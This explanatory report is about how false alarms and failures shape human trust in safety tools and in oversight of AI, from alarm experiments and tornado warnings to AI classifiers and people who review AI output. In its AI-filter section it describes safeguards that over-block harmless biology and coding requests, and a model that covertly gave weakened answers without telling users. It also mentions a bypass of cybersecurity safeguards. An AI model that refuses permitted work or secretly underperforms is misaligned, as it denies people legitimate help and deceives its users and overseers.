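Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, suggested in the early 2000s that false alarms and misses affect people differently. False alarms should reduce compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, because they show that alarms can be wrong. Misses should reduce reliance, the tendency to assume all is well when no alarm sounds, because they show that silence doesn't always mean safety. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, tested whether the two responses are independent. If they are, people could learn to doubt a tool's alarms and still relax when it is quiet.

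In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks to do at once. The students used a joystick to stop a ball from drifting and watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, pressing a key if the reading left its safe range. This happened in 40 of the 80 trials.

One group of students had no alarm to help them with the gauge, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in only 60% of trials. One alarm's 32 errors were all false alarms, and the other's 32 were all missed faults. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

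| Type of alarm | Average time to report a fault | Time to report a fault when the alarm sounded | Skill at telling faults from normal readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | n/a | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Students whose alarm gave false warnings took four times as long to act on a real one as students whose alarm was perfect, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse than students with no alarm. Missed warnings didn't slow students' responses when the alarm did sound.

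So far this fits Meyer's account, but false alarms seem to have reduced reliance as well. Before any alarm sounded, students in the false-alarm group controlled the ball worse than those with the perfect alarm, which suggests they were watching the gauge. They did not need to, because the gauge was always fine when their alarm was silent.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss until much later, if at all. Repeated false alarms could therefore convince them that the device is unreliable in general. A simpler explanation is that this alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so the students may have kept glancing at the gauge to be ready for the next one. In another experiment, with aids that were right between 55% and 100% of the time, each kind of mistake reduced both compliance and reliance, though false alarms mainly reduced compliance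 and misses mainly reduced reliance.

According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most laboratory studies of alarm systems find that people don't follow them enough, and that the person and the system together often do worse than the system would alone. The evidence on how many false alarms people will tolerate is less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings about road hazards. That paper also cites a simulator study in which false alarms were useful, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed something.

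Dixon's experiment had only about eight students in each group. Its conditions also favored the alarm more than real ones would. Half the trials contained a fault, so even the alarm prone to false positives was right 56% of the times it sounded, compared with 8% for the company's monitor. Students also saw after every trial whether they had responded correctly, while a company may never find out that an alarm it dismissed was real.

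### Tornado warnings

Roughly three-quarters of American tornado warnings between 1986 and 2004 were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties during that period in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms, adjusting for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

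This is the best evidence that false alarms can kill people, but it doesn't show whether anyone failed to take shelter because of them. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that among residents of the southeastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

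Lim and colleagues don't refute the casualty figures, because the two studies measured different things and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. But if residents don't know how often their local warnings are wrong, it is harder to see how false alarms could have caused all those extra deaths. Areas with many false alarms may differ in some way that the adjustments didn't cover.

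Forecasters have since tried to reduce false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they adopted "a higher threshold for warning", but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his own paper with Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning time have about equal effects on casualties. Forecasters therefore couldn't expect to save lives just by accepting shorter warnings in exchange for fewer false alarms, and would need better forecasts.

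### Drug alerts in hospitals

The most similar existing tool to the prescription checker is the drug alert, which appears when a doctor orders a medicine that may harm the patient. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

A doctor may have good reason to override an alert, such as already knowing about an interaction and having a plan to monitor the patient. In a 2014 paper, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians had overridden 53% of about 157,000 alerts from outpatient clinics. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The many inappropriate overrides presumably happen because doctors who dismiss alerts all day stop reading them properly.

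Hospitals can reduce the problem by interrupting doctors less. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two American hospitals whose alerts drew on the same drug-interaction information. One hospital sorted alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the interrupting alerts at the first and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100% and 34%, though the 100% is weak evidence of trust because the first hospital's software didn't let doctors proceed with those orders.

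Hospitals have kept their alerts even though doctors have been overriding them for twenty years. Doctors dismiss the alerts individually, so a hospital can truthfully report that it has adopted a safety measure that its doctors mostly ignore.

### Drivers who switch off lane-keeping systems

Disuse is easier to observe in cars, because researchers can look at the dashboard and see whether a system is on. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, checked 983 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for servicing. All of them had a system that warns drivers who drift out of their lane or steers them back, but only 51% of these systems were on. For other crash-avoidance systems, the figure was at least 90%.

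Many lane alerts are correct but useless. The car is leaving its lane because the driver is changing lanes on purpose and hasn't signalled. An engineer wouldn't count such an alert as a false alarm, but the driver probably would.

Seven years after that survey, the systems were much more popular. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, checked 2,384 cars from six manufacturers in 2023 and found the lane system on in 87% of them. Manufacturers had changed several things in the meantime:

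- Nearly all the cars could now steer themselves back into the lane. In the earlier survey, most could only give a warning.
- More systems vibrated the steering wheel or seat instead of beeping. Drivers of the two makes that kept visual and audible alerts left them on much less often.
- In just over half the cars, turning the system off meant going through a menu instead of pressing a button.

The last of these raises use without making drivers like the system more. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) credits both better design and growing acceptance, but the surveys can't separate the two effects, partly because they covered different manufacturers. In 2023 the share of systems left on still ranged from 56% to 99% across makes, so a driver's general opinion of automation can't be the main influence.

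In a separate survey, over 60% of drivers said they would be open to leaving on an alarm that sounds when they exceed the speed limit, but Cox and colleagues found the alarm on in only 14% of the cars that had one. Silent speed warnings were on in 70%. A poll showing strong public support for AI safety tools might similarly overstate how many people will tolerate them on an ordinary working day.

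People seem to mind frequent alerts most. According to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, 87% of nearly 3,500 surveyed owners said they usually or always left on the system, which warns inattentive drivers. The few who had turned it off complained that its alerts were annoying and too frequent.

### The seat-belt interlock

Annoyed users can sometimes do more than switch off a device. From August 1973 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, required all new cars to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats fastened their seat belts. Few Americans wore belts at the time. According to National Academies figures, the use of lap belts alone was 9% to 16% in cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years.

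The seat belt interlock increased belt use at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study at 138 sites in which 59% of drivers of 1974 cars with interlocks wore belts, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. A second study, in 19 cities, found 67% compared with 28%. But many owners disconnected the device or found ways around it. A few years later, according to Automotive Fleet, only 29% of people in 1974 cars wore belts.

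NHTSA had some warning of this. Before making the rule, it had funded only one comparison, which used rental cars, and about a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car. The interlock also stopped people from doing harmless things without a belt, such as idling the engine or moving the car a few metres.

Angry drivers wrote to Congress, which abolished the requirement in 1974, little more than a year after it took effect. Congress also barred NHTSA from requiring a continuous buzzer. New cars instead got a light and a chime that lasted up to eight seconds. When researchers tested this reminder in rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. In surveys reported by Automotive Fleet, overall belt use fell from 25% to about 20% over the next few years.

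The backlash also reached measures unrelated to the device. In the same year, Congress withdrew a programme that rewarded states for passing belt laws, according to the National Academies. Their researchers noted that the 1974 law still prevented NHTSA in 2004 from requiring belt reminders that might have worked.

Seat belts themselves recovered. Tennessee passed the first law requiring child safety seats in 1977, and every state had one by 1985. In 1984 the federal government ordered carmakers to install automatic protection such as airbags, but said it might drop the order if states covering two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. The carmakers then lobbied hard for belt laws. By 1992 the laws covered 93% of Americans, and by the early 2000s about 75% of people wore belts.

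The rejection of one safety device set back a whole family of measures for about a decade, and one of them for much longer, but it didn't end support for the goal. The interlock is a closer match for an AI safety tool that blocks people from doing ordinary work than for an AI monitor that gives false alarms, because the interlock's problem wasn't unreliability. It also shows why adoption figures from a tool's first months can't be trusted, since the 59% figure looked like a great success until people learned how to disconnect the interlock.

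### AI-text detectors

Universities have recently abandoned an AI safety tool, the detector of AI-written text, because of its false alarms. These detectors, which are themselves AI, estimate whether a student used a chatbot to write an essay. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) told instructors at Washington State University that the university had ended its contract for Turnitin's detector.

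Turnitin says it wrongly flags 1% to 2% of human-written papers. Washington State ran 148,547 assignments through the detector in autumn 2024, so Davis calculates that even a 1% rate would have meant about 1,485 false flags. The true number would be somewhat lower, since AI presumably wrote some of the assignments. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) had used the same reasoning to estimate 750 false flags in 75,000 papers. Washington State's hearing board cleared the student in a third of its AI-use cases between 2023 and 2025 because the instructor had no evidence apart from the detector.

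Students' use of AI isn't rare, so by Turnitin's own figures most flags were probably right, unlike when the harm is rare and most alarms are false. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) cites a calculation by Bassett and colleagues with the same error rates as the company's monitor, a 90% chance of catching AI text and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging human text. At those rates, 48% of flags would be correct if AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 96% would be correct if it wrote 20%.

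Independent tests show worse results. The advisory describes one study in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. In another, Turnitin's accuracy on AI text fell from 50% to 8% after simple edits of the kind a student might make. A detector that wrongly flags non-native writers and misses edited AI text would deserve to lose trust even if most of its flags were correct.

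Instructors also have no way to check an AI detector's flag. When plagiarism software finds a match, the instructor and student can read the copied document together, but an AI score gives them no source to compare. Washington State cancelled Turnitin's AI detector and decided not to endorse any AI detector, but it kept Turnitin's plagiarism checker, so the distrust didn't spread to another product from the same company.

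Some instructors objected to the cancellation. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) points out that the university already prohibited using the detector as the only evidence of cheating. Some faculty had used a flag only as a reason to look more closely, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. A company would use a monitor with 92% false alarms in the same way. This can be sensible if everyone remembers that a flag isn't proof, but the cases of the cleared students suggest that some people forgot.

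The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) announced the same decision, effective September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia followed in January 2026, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026). These universities still care about cheating. Mount Royal's working group recommends writing in class, staged drafts and oral defences, all of which replace an automated tool with human oversight. Universities can do this because they have a manageable number of essays and already employ people to read them, but a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day can't.

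### AI safety filters that block legitimate work

AI developers use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to block requests that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Anthropic's researchers tested an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). On 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the model's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

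*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that checks in two stages. The first check uses little compute, reads everything, and passes anything suspicious to a stronger second check. This is a good way to reduce false alarms. If the company in the earlier example added a second check that kept 95% of its monitor's true alarms and cleared 95% of the false ones, about 86 true and 50 false alarms would remain, so 63% would be real instead of 8%. The benefit would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes. The two-stage system's published refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%.

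Error rates didn't stay that low once more dangerous models arrived. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Blocked requests go to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, knowing this would frustrate people with harmless ones.

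| System | Published figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, January 2025 | 0.38 percentage points | Rise in refusals across 5,000 conversations |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, January 2026 | 0.05% | Refusals in real traffic |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions in which any safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly |
| Fable 5 after its biology update, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Biology requests sent to the weaker model |

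These figures aren't comparable with each other, and none of them gives the share of blocks that were mistaken. Outsiders can't use them to tell whether a blocked user was more likely to be a terrorist or a student revising for an exam, though students are very probably more common.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the deliberate over-blocking a "safety margin". The reasoning is sound if misses are bad enough. If allowing one harmful request does 100,000 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one, it is worth blocking any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly everyone affected is innocent. But the people wrongly blocked get almost none of the benefit. Drivers rebelled even against seat belts, which protect the wearer, whereas a biology filter protects strangers from an attack that will probably never happen.

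The angriest reaction described in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) was to a restriction that Anthropic expected to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. The company apologised and made the restriction visible. Secrecy clearly mattered more here than the number of false alarms, and it would also have kept users from learning when to trust the model.

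Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the episode strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If others agree with him, a badly designed safety tool can reduce support for rules as well as for the tool, much as the interlock reduced support for seat belt laws.

Anthropic made its filters stricter after a miss. Days after the launch, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It admitted that this classifier would also flag more harmless coding requests. Because users notice false alarms while governments notice misses, a developer who responds to whichever complaint came last may alternate between making its filters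 too strict and too loose.

Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but still triggered more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, a weaker model. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that strong safeguards would remain for the general public and invited organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity to apply for a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a similar arrangement for security work. OpenAI also warns developers that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research.

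Letting verified users past the filter is a clever response to the base-rate problem. It exempts many of the people who cause false alarms, such as vaccine researchers, so a larger share of the remaining alarms should be real. But it depends on checking identities well, and it doesn't help harmless users who aren't verified, such as a curious teenager.

These changes resemble the redesign of lane-keeping systems more than the end of the interlock. Customers complained, and developers adjusted the filters instead of removing them. But drivers could turn off their lane alerts, while Fable users can only switch to another product, perhaps a model they can download and run with no outside filter. The number who have switched isn't public. They do have a reason to, because over-blocking makes a model less useful. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond,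 a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing affected by its safeguards.

### Warnings about AI that have not come true

Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe differ from the alarms in the experiments and field studies above, which sound repeatedly and turn out right or wrong within seconds or hours. Dixon's students, for example, had 80 trials and got feedback after each one. People have warned about AI for years and nothing catastrophic has happened, which can make them look like a faulty alarm, but a warning that AI may cause a disaster at some point in the next few decades hasn't yet been shown right or wrong.

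The lower the risk a forecaster predicted, the less a quiet period should count against her. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% a year, another puts it at zero, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. After five years without a catastrophe, the listener should still give the first expert about a 47% chance of being right, because her estimate implied a 90% chance that none would happen in that time.

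Now suppose one expert says there is a 90% chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years, and another says 10%. If it doesn't arrive, the listener's confidence in the first expert should fall from 50% to 10%. That is a real false alarm, and the people who made such forecasts should lose credibility. The reaction to GPT-5 suggests that some officials don't distinguish between the two kinds of claim, particularly when the same person has made both.

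Warnings can also look false because people acted on them. If a developer blocks a dangerous biology request, no harm follows, but none would have followed from a harmless request either, so the outcome doesn't show whether the block was needed. Tornado warnings are easier to check because a tornado leaves a track that researchers can compare with the warning.

Still, the public may not judge forecasts of catastrophe by these rules. Disappointed listeners may react to the tone of a warning and forget the probability attached to it. But the residents in Lim's study were no less likely to take shelter in counties with more false alarms, so people don't automatically stop listening. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, but a law that delays a profitable new model costs its developer a lot of money, which gives the developer a motive to remind everyone of each failed forecast.

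Slow feedback is a problem for the worried expert too. If five quiet years hardly count against her, they can't do much to confirm her judgement either, so a legislator has little to go on except her record on other questions. She could improve that record by publishing predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether the next generation of models will be able to get past a particular monitor by a particular date.

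## Whether people who trust AI less check it better

Someone who stops trusting a tool may ignore it, but she may also start checking its work more carefully. The optimistic case relies on the second response. In the earlier hospital example, doctors caught more of the scribe's errors by reading more notes. That example assumed that a doctor who reads a note carefully always spots any error in it and never "corrects" a note that was right. Experiments on people supervising automation give little support to either assumption.

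### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency and on automation bias, a related problem in which people accept a system's output instead of looking at the evidence. Complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Most jobs in which AI is worth buying involve such competing tasks. A doctor, for example, would have less need for AI to write her notes if she had no other work.

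Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how a habit of checking less may grow. Each time the system is right, people trust it a little more and put less effort into checking. Nothing bad happens, which encourages them to check even less. If an AI system makes one serious error in 1,000 cases, someone who skips every check misses no serious error in 999 of them.

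Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Both problems depend on where people direct their attention, and an expert who has used a reliable system for years has had time to learn that she can look elsewhere. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time and the least experienced about 80%. When it was wrong, experience helped a lot, but accuracy still fell to 46% for the most experienced, compared with 20% for the least experienced.

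The review also concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that instructions don't prevent automation bias. Telling a doctor to check carefully gives her no hint about which notes contain errors.

### Trainees who met failures during practice

Experiencing a failure seems to improve people's checking more than hearing that one is possible. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analysed data from 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid then worked perfectly for about half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the others.

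In the main session, the students who had experienced missed alarms looked at about 19 system readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 for those who had only been warned.

| Error in the main session | Students with a warning only | Students who had also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
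| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The warning alone had very little effect, but after one real failure the first group nearly matched the second. No one learned to question diagnoses from experiencing missed alarms, however. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis were those who had been checking diagnoses thoroughly all along, whichever group they were in.

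Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the same research group, which tested the reverse. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. According to Manzey and colleagues, about a fifth of the participants in that research still followed a wrong diagnosis. These experiments had only about a dozen students per group, so they could have missed a modest benefit for the other kind of error.

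If people learn this narrowly, the scribe's accident would improve checking less than in the optimistic case. A doctor who has read about an invented drug may search every note for drugs the patient never took and still miss a drug that the scribe left out. If trust is functionally specific, as Lee and See describe, the accident would not make pharmacists distrust the prescription checker undeservedly, but it would not make them more careful with it either.

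An employer can give staff useful experience without waiting for an accident. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff inspect. A hospital could plant errors in practice notes, though it would have to include every kind of error it wanted doctors to catch.

### The first failure after a reliable run

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 88 engineering students use a similar aid, which gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

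| Correct diagnoses before the last, wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One earlier failure cut the error rate by about three-quarters. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to accept the wrong one, but the longest run lasted only about two hours, and complacency at work may take months to develop.

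Checking also didn't fade quickly once the aid worked again. Students who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each of the 20 correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and neither figure changed significantly during the session. Their trust in the aid had partly recovered by then, so they kept checking carefully even after losing some of the distrust that presumably made them careful. They also didn't take significantly longer over their checks. But these were paid volunteers in a laboratory, and staff on a ward that has had no accident for a year might behave quite differently.

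Students who looked at the evidence didn't always catch the aid's mistake. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other 5 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid, but 4 of them couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. In the first experiment, students who caught the mistake had slowed down when a reading didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who saw the readings and still accepted it had kept to their usual speed.

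A hospital that measured oversight by counting the notes its doctors opened would have recorded these students as careful. After an accident, a board could easily order more checking, see more signed notes and conclude that patients were safer.

### Checking more and overruling correctly

Extra checking is most useful on the cases most likely to be wrong, but people may avoid checking those because they take the most work. In Manzey's first experiment, students checked diagnoses of simple and moderately complex faults almost completely. They checked diagnoses of the most complex faults less thoroughly, particularly when using the most highly automated aid.

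A reviewer who has found a suspicious case must still decide whether the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims, 950 of them correctly, and an official can overrule it. When she overrules a decision, she fixes an error if it was one of the 50 wrong ones and otherwise creates one.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions overruled (of 50) | Right decisions overruled (of 950) | Errors at the end |
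|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Trusting | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Distrustful | 35 | 95 | 110 |
| Discerning | 35 | 10 | 25 |

The distrustful reviewer corrects 15 more of the AI's errors than the trusting one, but she also changes 85 more correct decisions to wrong ones. With her, the office makes more than twice as many errors as it would have if the AI had decided alone. The discerning reviewer corrects as many errors as the distrustful one without making those 85 extra mistakes, because she can tell which decisions to doubt.

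Total errors can be the wrong measure when some errors do more harm than others. The distrustful reviewer is still preferable to the trusting one if leaving an AI error in place is at least six times as bad as overruling a correct decision. That is easy to believe about a lethal dose that a phone call to the doctor could prevent, but harder to believe about benefit claims, where a wrong refusal hurts the claimant equally whether software or an official made it.

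The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If each reviewer kept overruling the same percentages of right and wrong decisions, the distrustful one would make fewer total errors only if the AI got more than about 23% of claims wrong. Indiscriminate distrust therefore causes more errors as AI improves. If a market crash made people lose faith in AI while the systems kept improving, they would overrule the AI more often when they had less reason to.

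### People reviewing current AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that its strength and duration seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Few experiments on current AI have measured people's trust in it beforehand. The best is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each figure came with a statement that it was correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same task.

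A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed what looked like an unrelated survey of their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes missed fewer of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. This held after the researchers adjusted for time spent on the task, so working more slowly doesn't fully explain it. The sceptics also changed more suggestions that were already correct.

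This is the strongest evidence that people who trust AI less check it better, but the experiment favoured sceptics because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. At that error rate, the distrustful official in the benefits example would leave about 214 errors in 1,000 claims, compared with 347 for the trusting one. An AI system that was wrong more than half the time would be unlikely to stay in use, and with a more accurate one the sceptics' unnecessary corrections would matter much more.

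Beck and colleagues also didn't make anyone sceptical. People who dislike AI may differ in other ways that help them spot errors, so turning an enthusiast into a sceptic might not improve her checking. The researchers did make the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. The participants apparently got no feedback on their answers, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to become more careful. Users of an AI scribe often aren't told about the errors they miss either.

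Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the accounting rules. Suspicion does little to make up for not knowing the rules. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but spoiled fewer correct answers. A doctor who has to rewrite any passage she rejects has a similar reason to let it pass. A performance bonus made no meaningful difference.

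An error in fluent text may be harder to notice than a wrong number in a table. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people judging language models' answers missed some of the errors, even though they had relevant backgrounds and knew the purpose of the experiment. They tended to trust long, fluent answers that sounded human.

Trust and agreement can also change separately. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software developers reviewed code changes with advice from a language model, whose explanations varied in detail. The amount of explanation affected both how much developers trusted the advice and how often they agreed with it, but in different ways. The researchers suspect that more explanation led developers to question the advice more often. A company might therefore get reviewers to check AI advice more closely by giving them something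 specific to question than by making them distrust the tool.

### Developers who know about failures

Coding agents run commands and open files as well as write code, so they need a different kind of checking. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any sign of it in the finished program. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review.

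Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and tire of approving requests. Developers working on systems that could injure people or disrupt operations also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

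The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their habits, and it can't show that learning about an incident changed anyone's behaviour. Perhaps developers who knew about incidents were more honest about cutting corners. Still, the result fits poorly with the claim that publicity about failures makes people check more. Developers who were more concerned about risks were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their requests, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

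Developers can know about an incident and still trust their own agents. The survey's closest measure of trust is how independently developers let their agents work, and it gave a different result. Developers who allowed more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review. Those who supervised their agents closely therefore seem to have checked more, though the two measures partly capture the same behaviour.

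Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were only slightly more careful about approving the agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. However, developers who habitually inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

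Lack of time is an obstacle to checking. In the survey, 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line can't keep up with what agents produce. Many wanted agents whose actions they could limit, observe and undo. Unlike distrust alone, an undo function protects a company even when the person approving the action isn't paying attention.

The survey results fit the spacecraft experiments better than they fit Beck's. Bahner's students gained little from a warning but a lot from experiencing a failure themselves. General disillusionment would come mostly from warnings, because far more people read about an AI accident than are involved in one.

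### Rules that assign oversight people can't do

Legislators often respond to distrust of AI by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Others set stricter requirements. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition.

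Green argues that these policies have two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a bad system, assign an official to oversee it and tell the public that a human is in charge. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official for failing to stop it.

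Human oversight made people less worried about a second algorithm in Longoni's experiments. If Green is right, that reassurance could be false and keep a dangerous system in use. Suppose the benefits office was about to scrap its AI after a scandal, but a new law let it keep the system as long as an official signed each decision. If the official had time to correct only 5 of the AI's 50 errors, the remaining 45 would leave claimants worse off than if the office had returned to a manual process that made 30.

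Green's first point is too strong if it means that people can never oversee automation well. In Manzey's second experiment, 42 of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail rejected its next wrong diagnosis. But those students had hours of training and readings that clearly contradicted the aid. A judge has no such readings when an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and she may never learn whether she was right to overrule it. She can see what happens if she releases the defendant, but if she keeps him in jail, she can't find out what he would have done.

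Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the agency's case. For the benefits office, useful evidence would include a trial with claims whose correct answers were already known. The trial should count how many of the algorithm's correct decisions officials overrule as well as how many errors they catch, because otherwise the distrustful reviewer would score as well as the discerning one.

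A requirement like this would probably be harder to pass than a rule that a human must approve each decision, because it takes longer to explain and agencies would have to pay for the trials. Disillusioned voters who want a person in charge may be satisfied with the simpler rule, especially if nobody publishes how often that person is wrong.

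## How trust and use come back after a failure

If distrust fades within weeks, it may delay a safety measure without preventing its adoption. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, operators' trust fell after a fault and came back soon afterwards, which gives some reason to expect a quick recovery. But that plant usually worked well. Many AI products start out unreliable and improve later, and people may be slower to forgive a bad start.

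### Systems that start badly and improve

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had 98 people judge whether each of 300 images contained more blue or more orange. This was hard to judge by eye because the split was always 51 to 49 and each image disappeared after 1.2 seconds, so an automated aid recommended an answer. For one group, the aid improved in steps from being right half the time to always being right. For the other, it got worse, going from always right to right half the time. Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten images.

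Trust fell in both groups. With the worsening aid, it held up for a while and then dropped. With the improving aid, it declined steadily and didn't recover even over the last 50 images, when the aid made no mistakes. Participants can't have been simply averaging the improving aid's results over all the images, because its cumulative accuracy rose from 50% after the first round to 75% by the end, which should have increased their trust.

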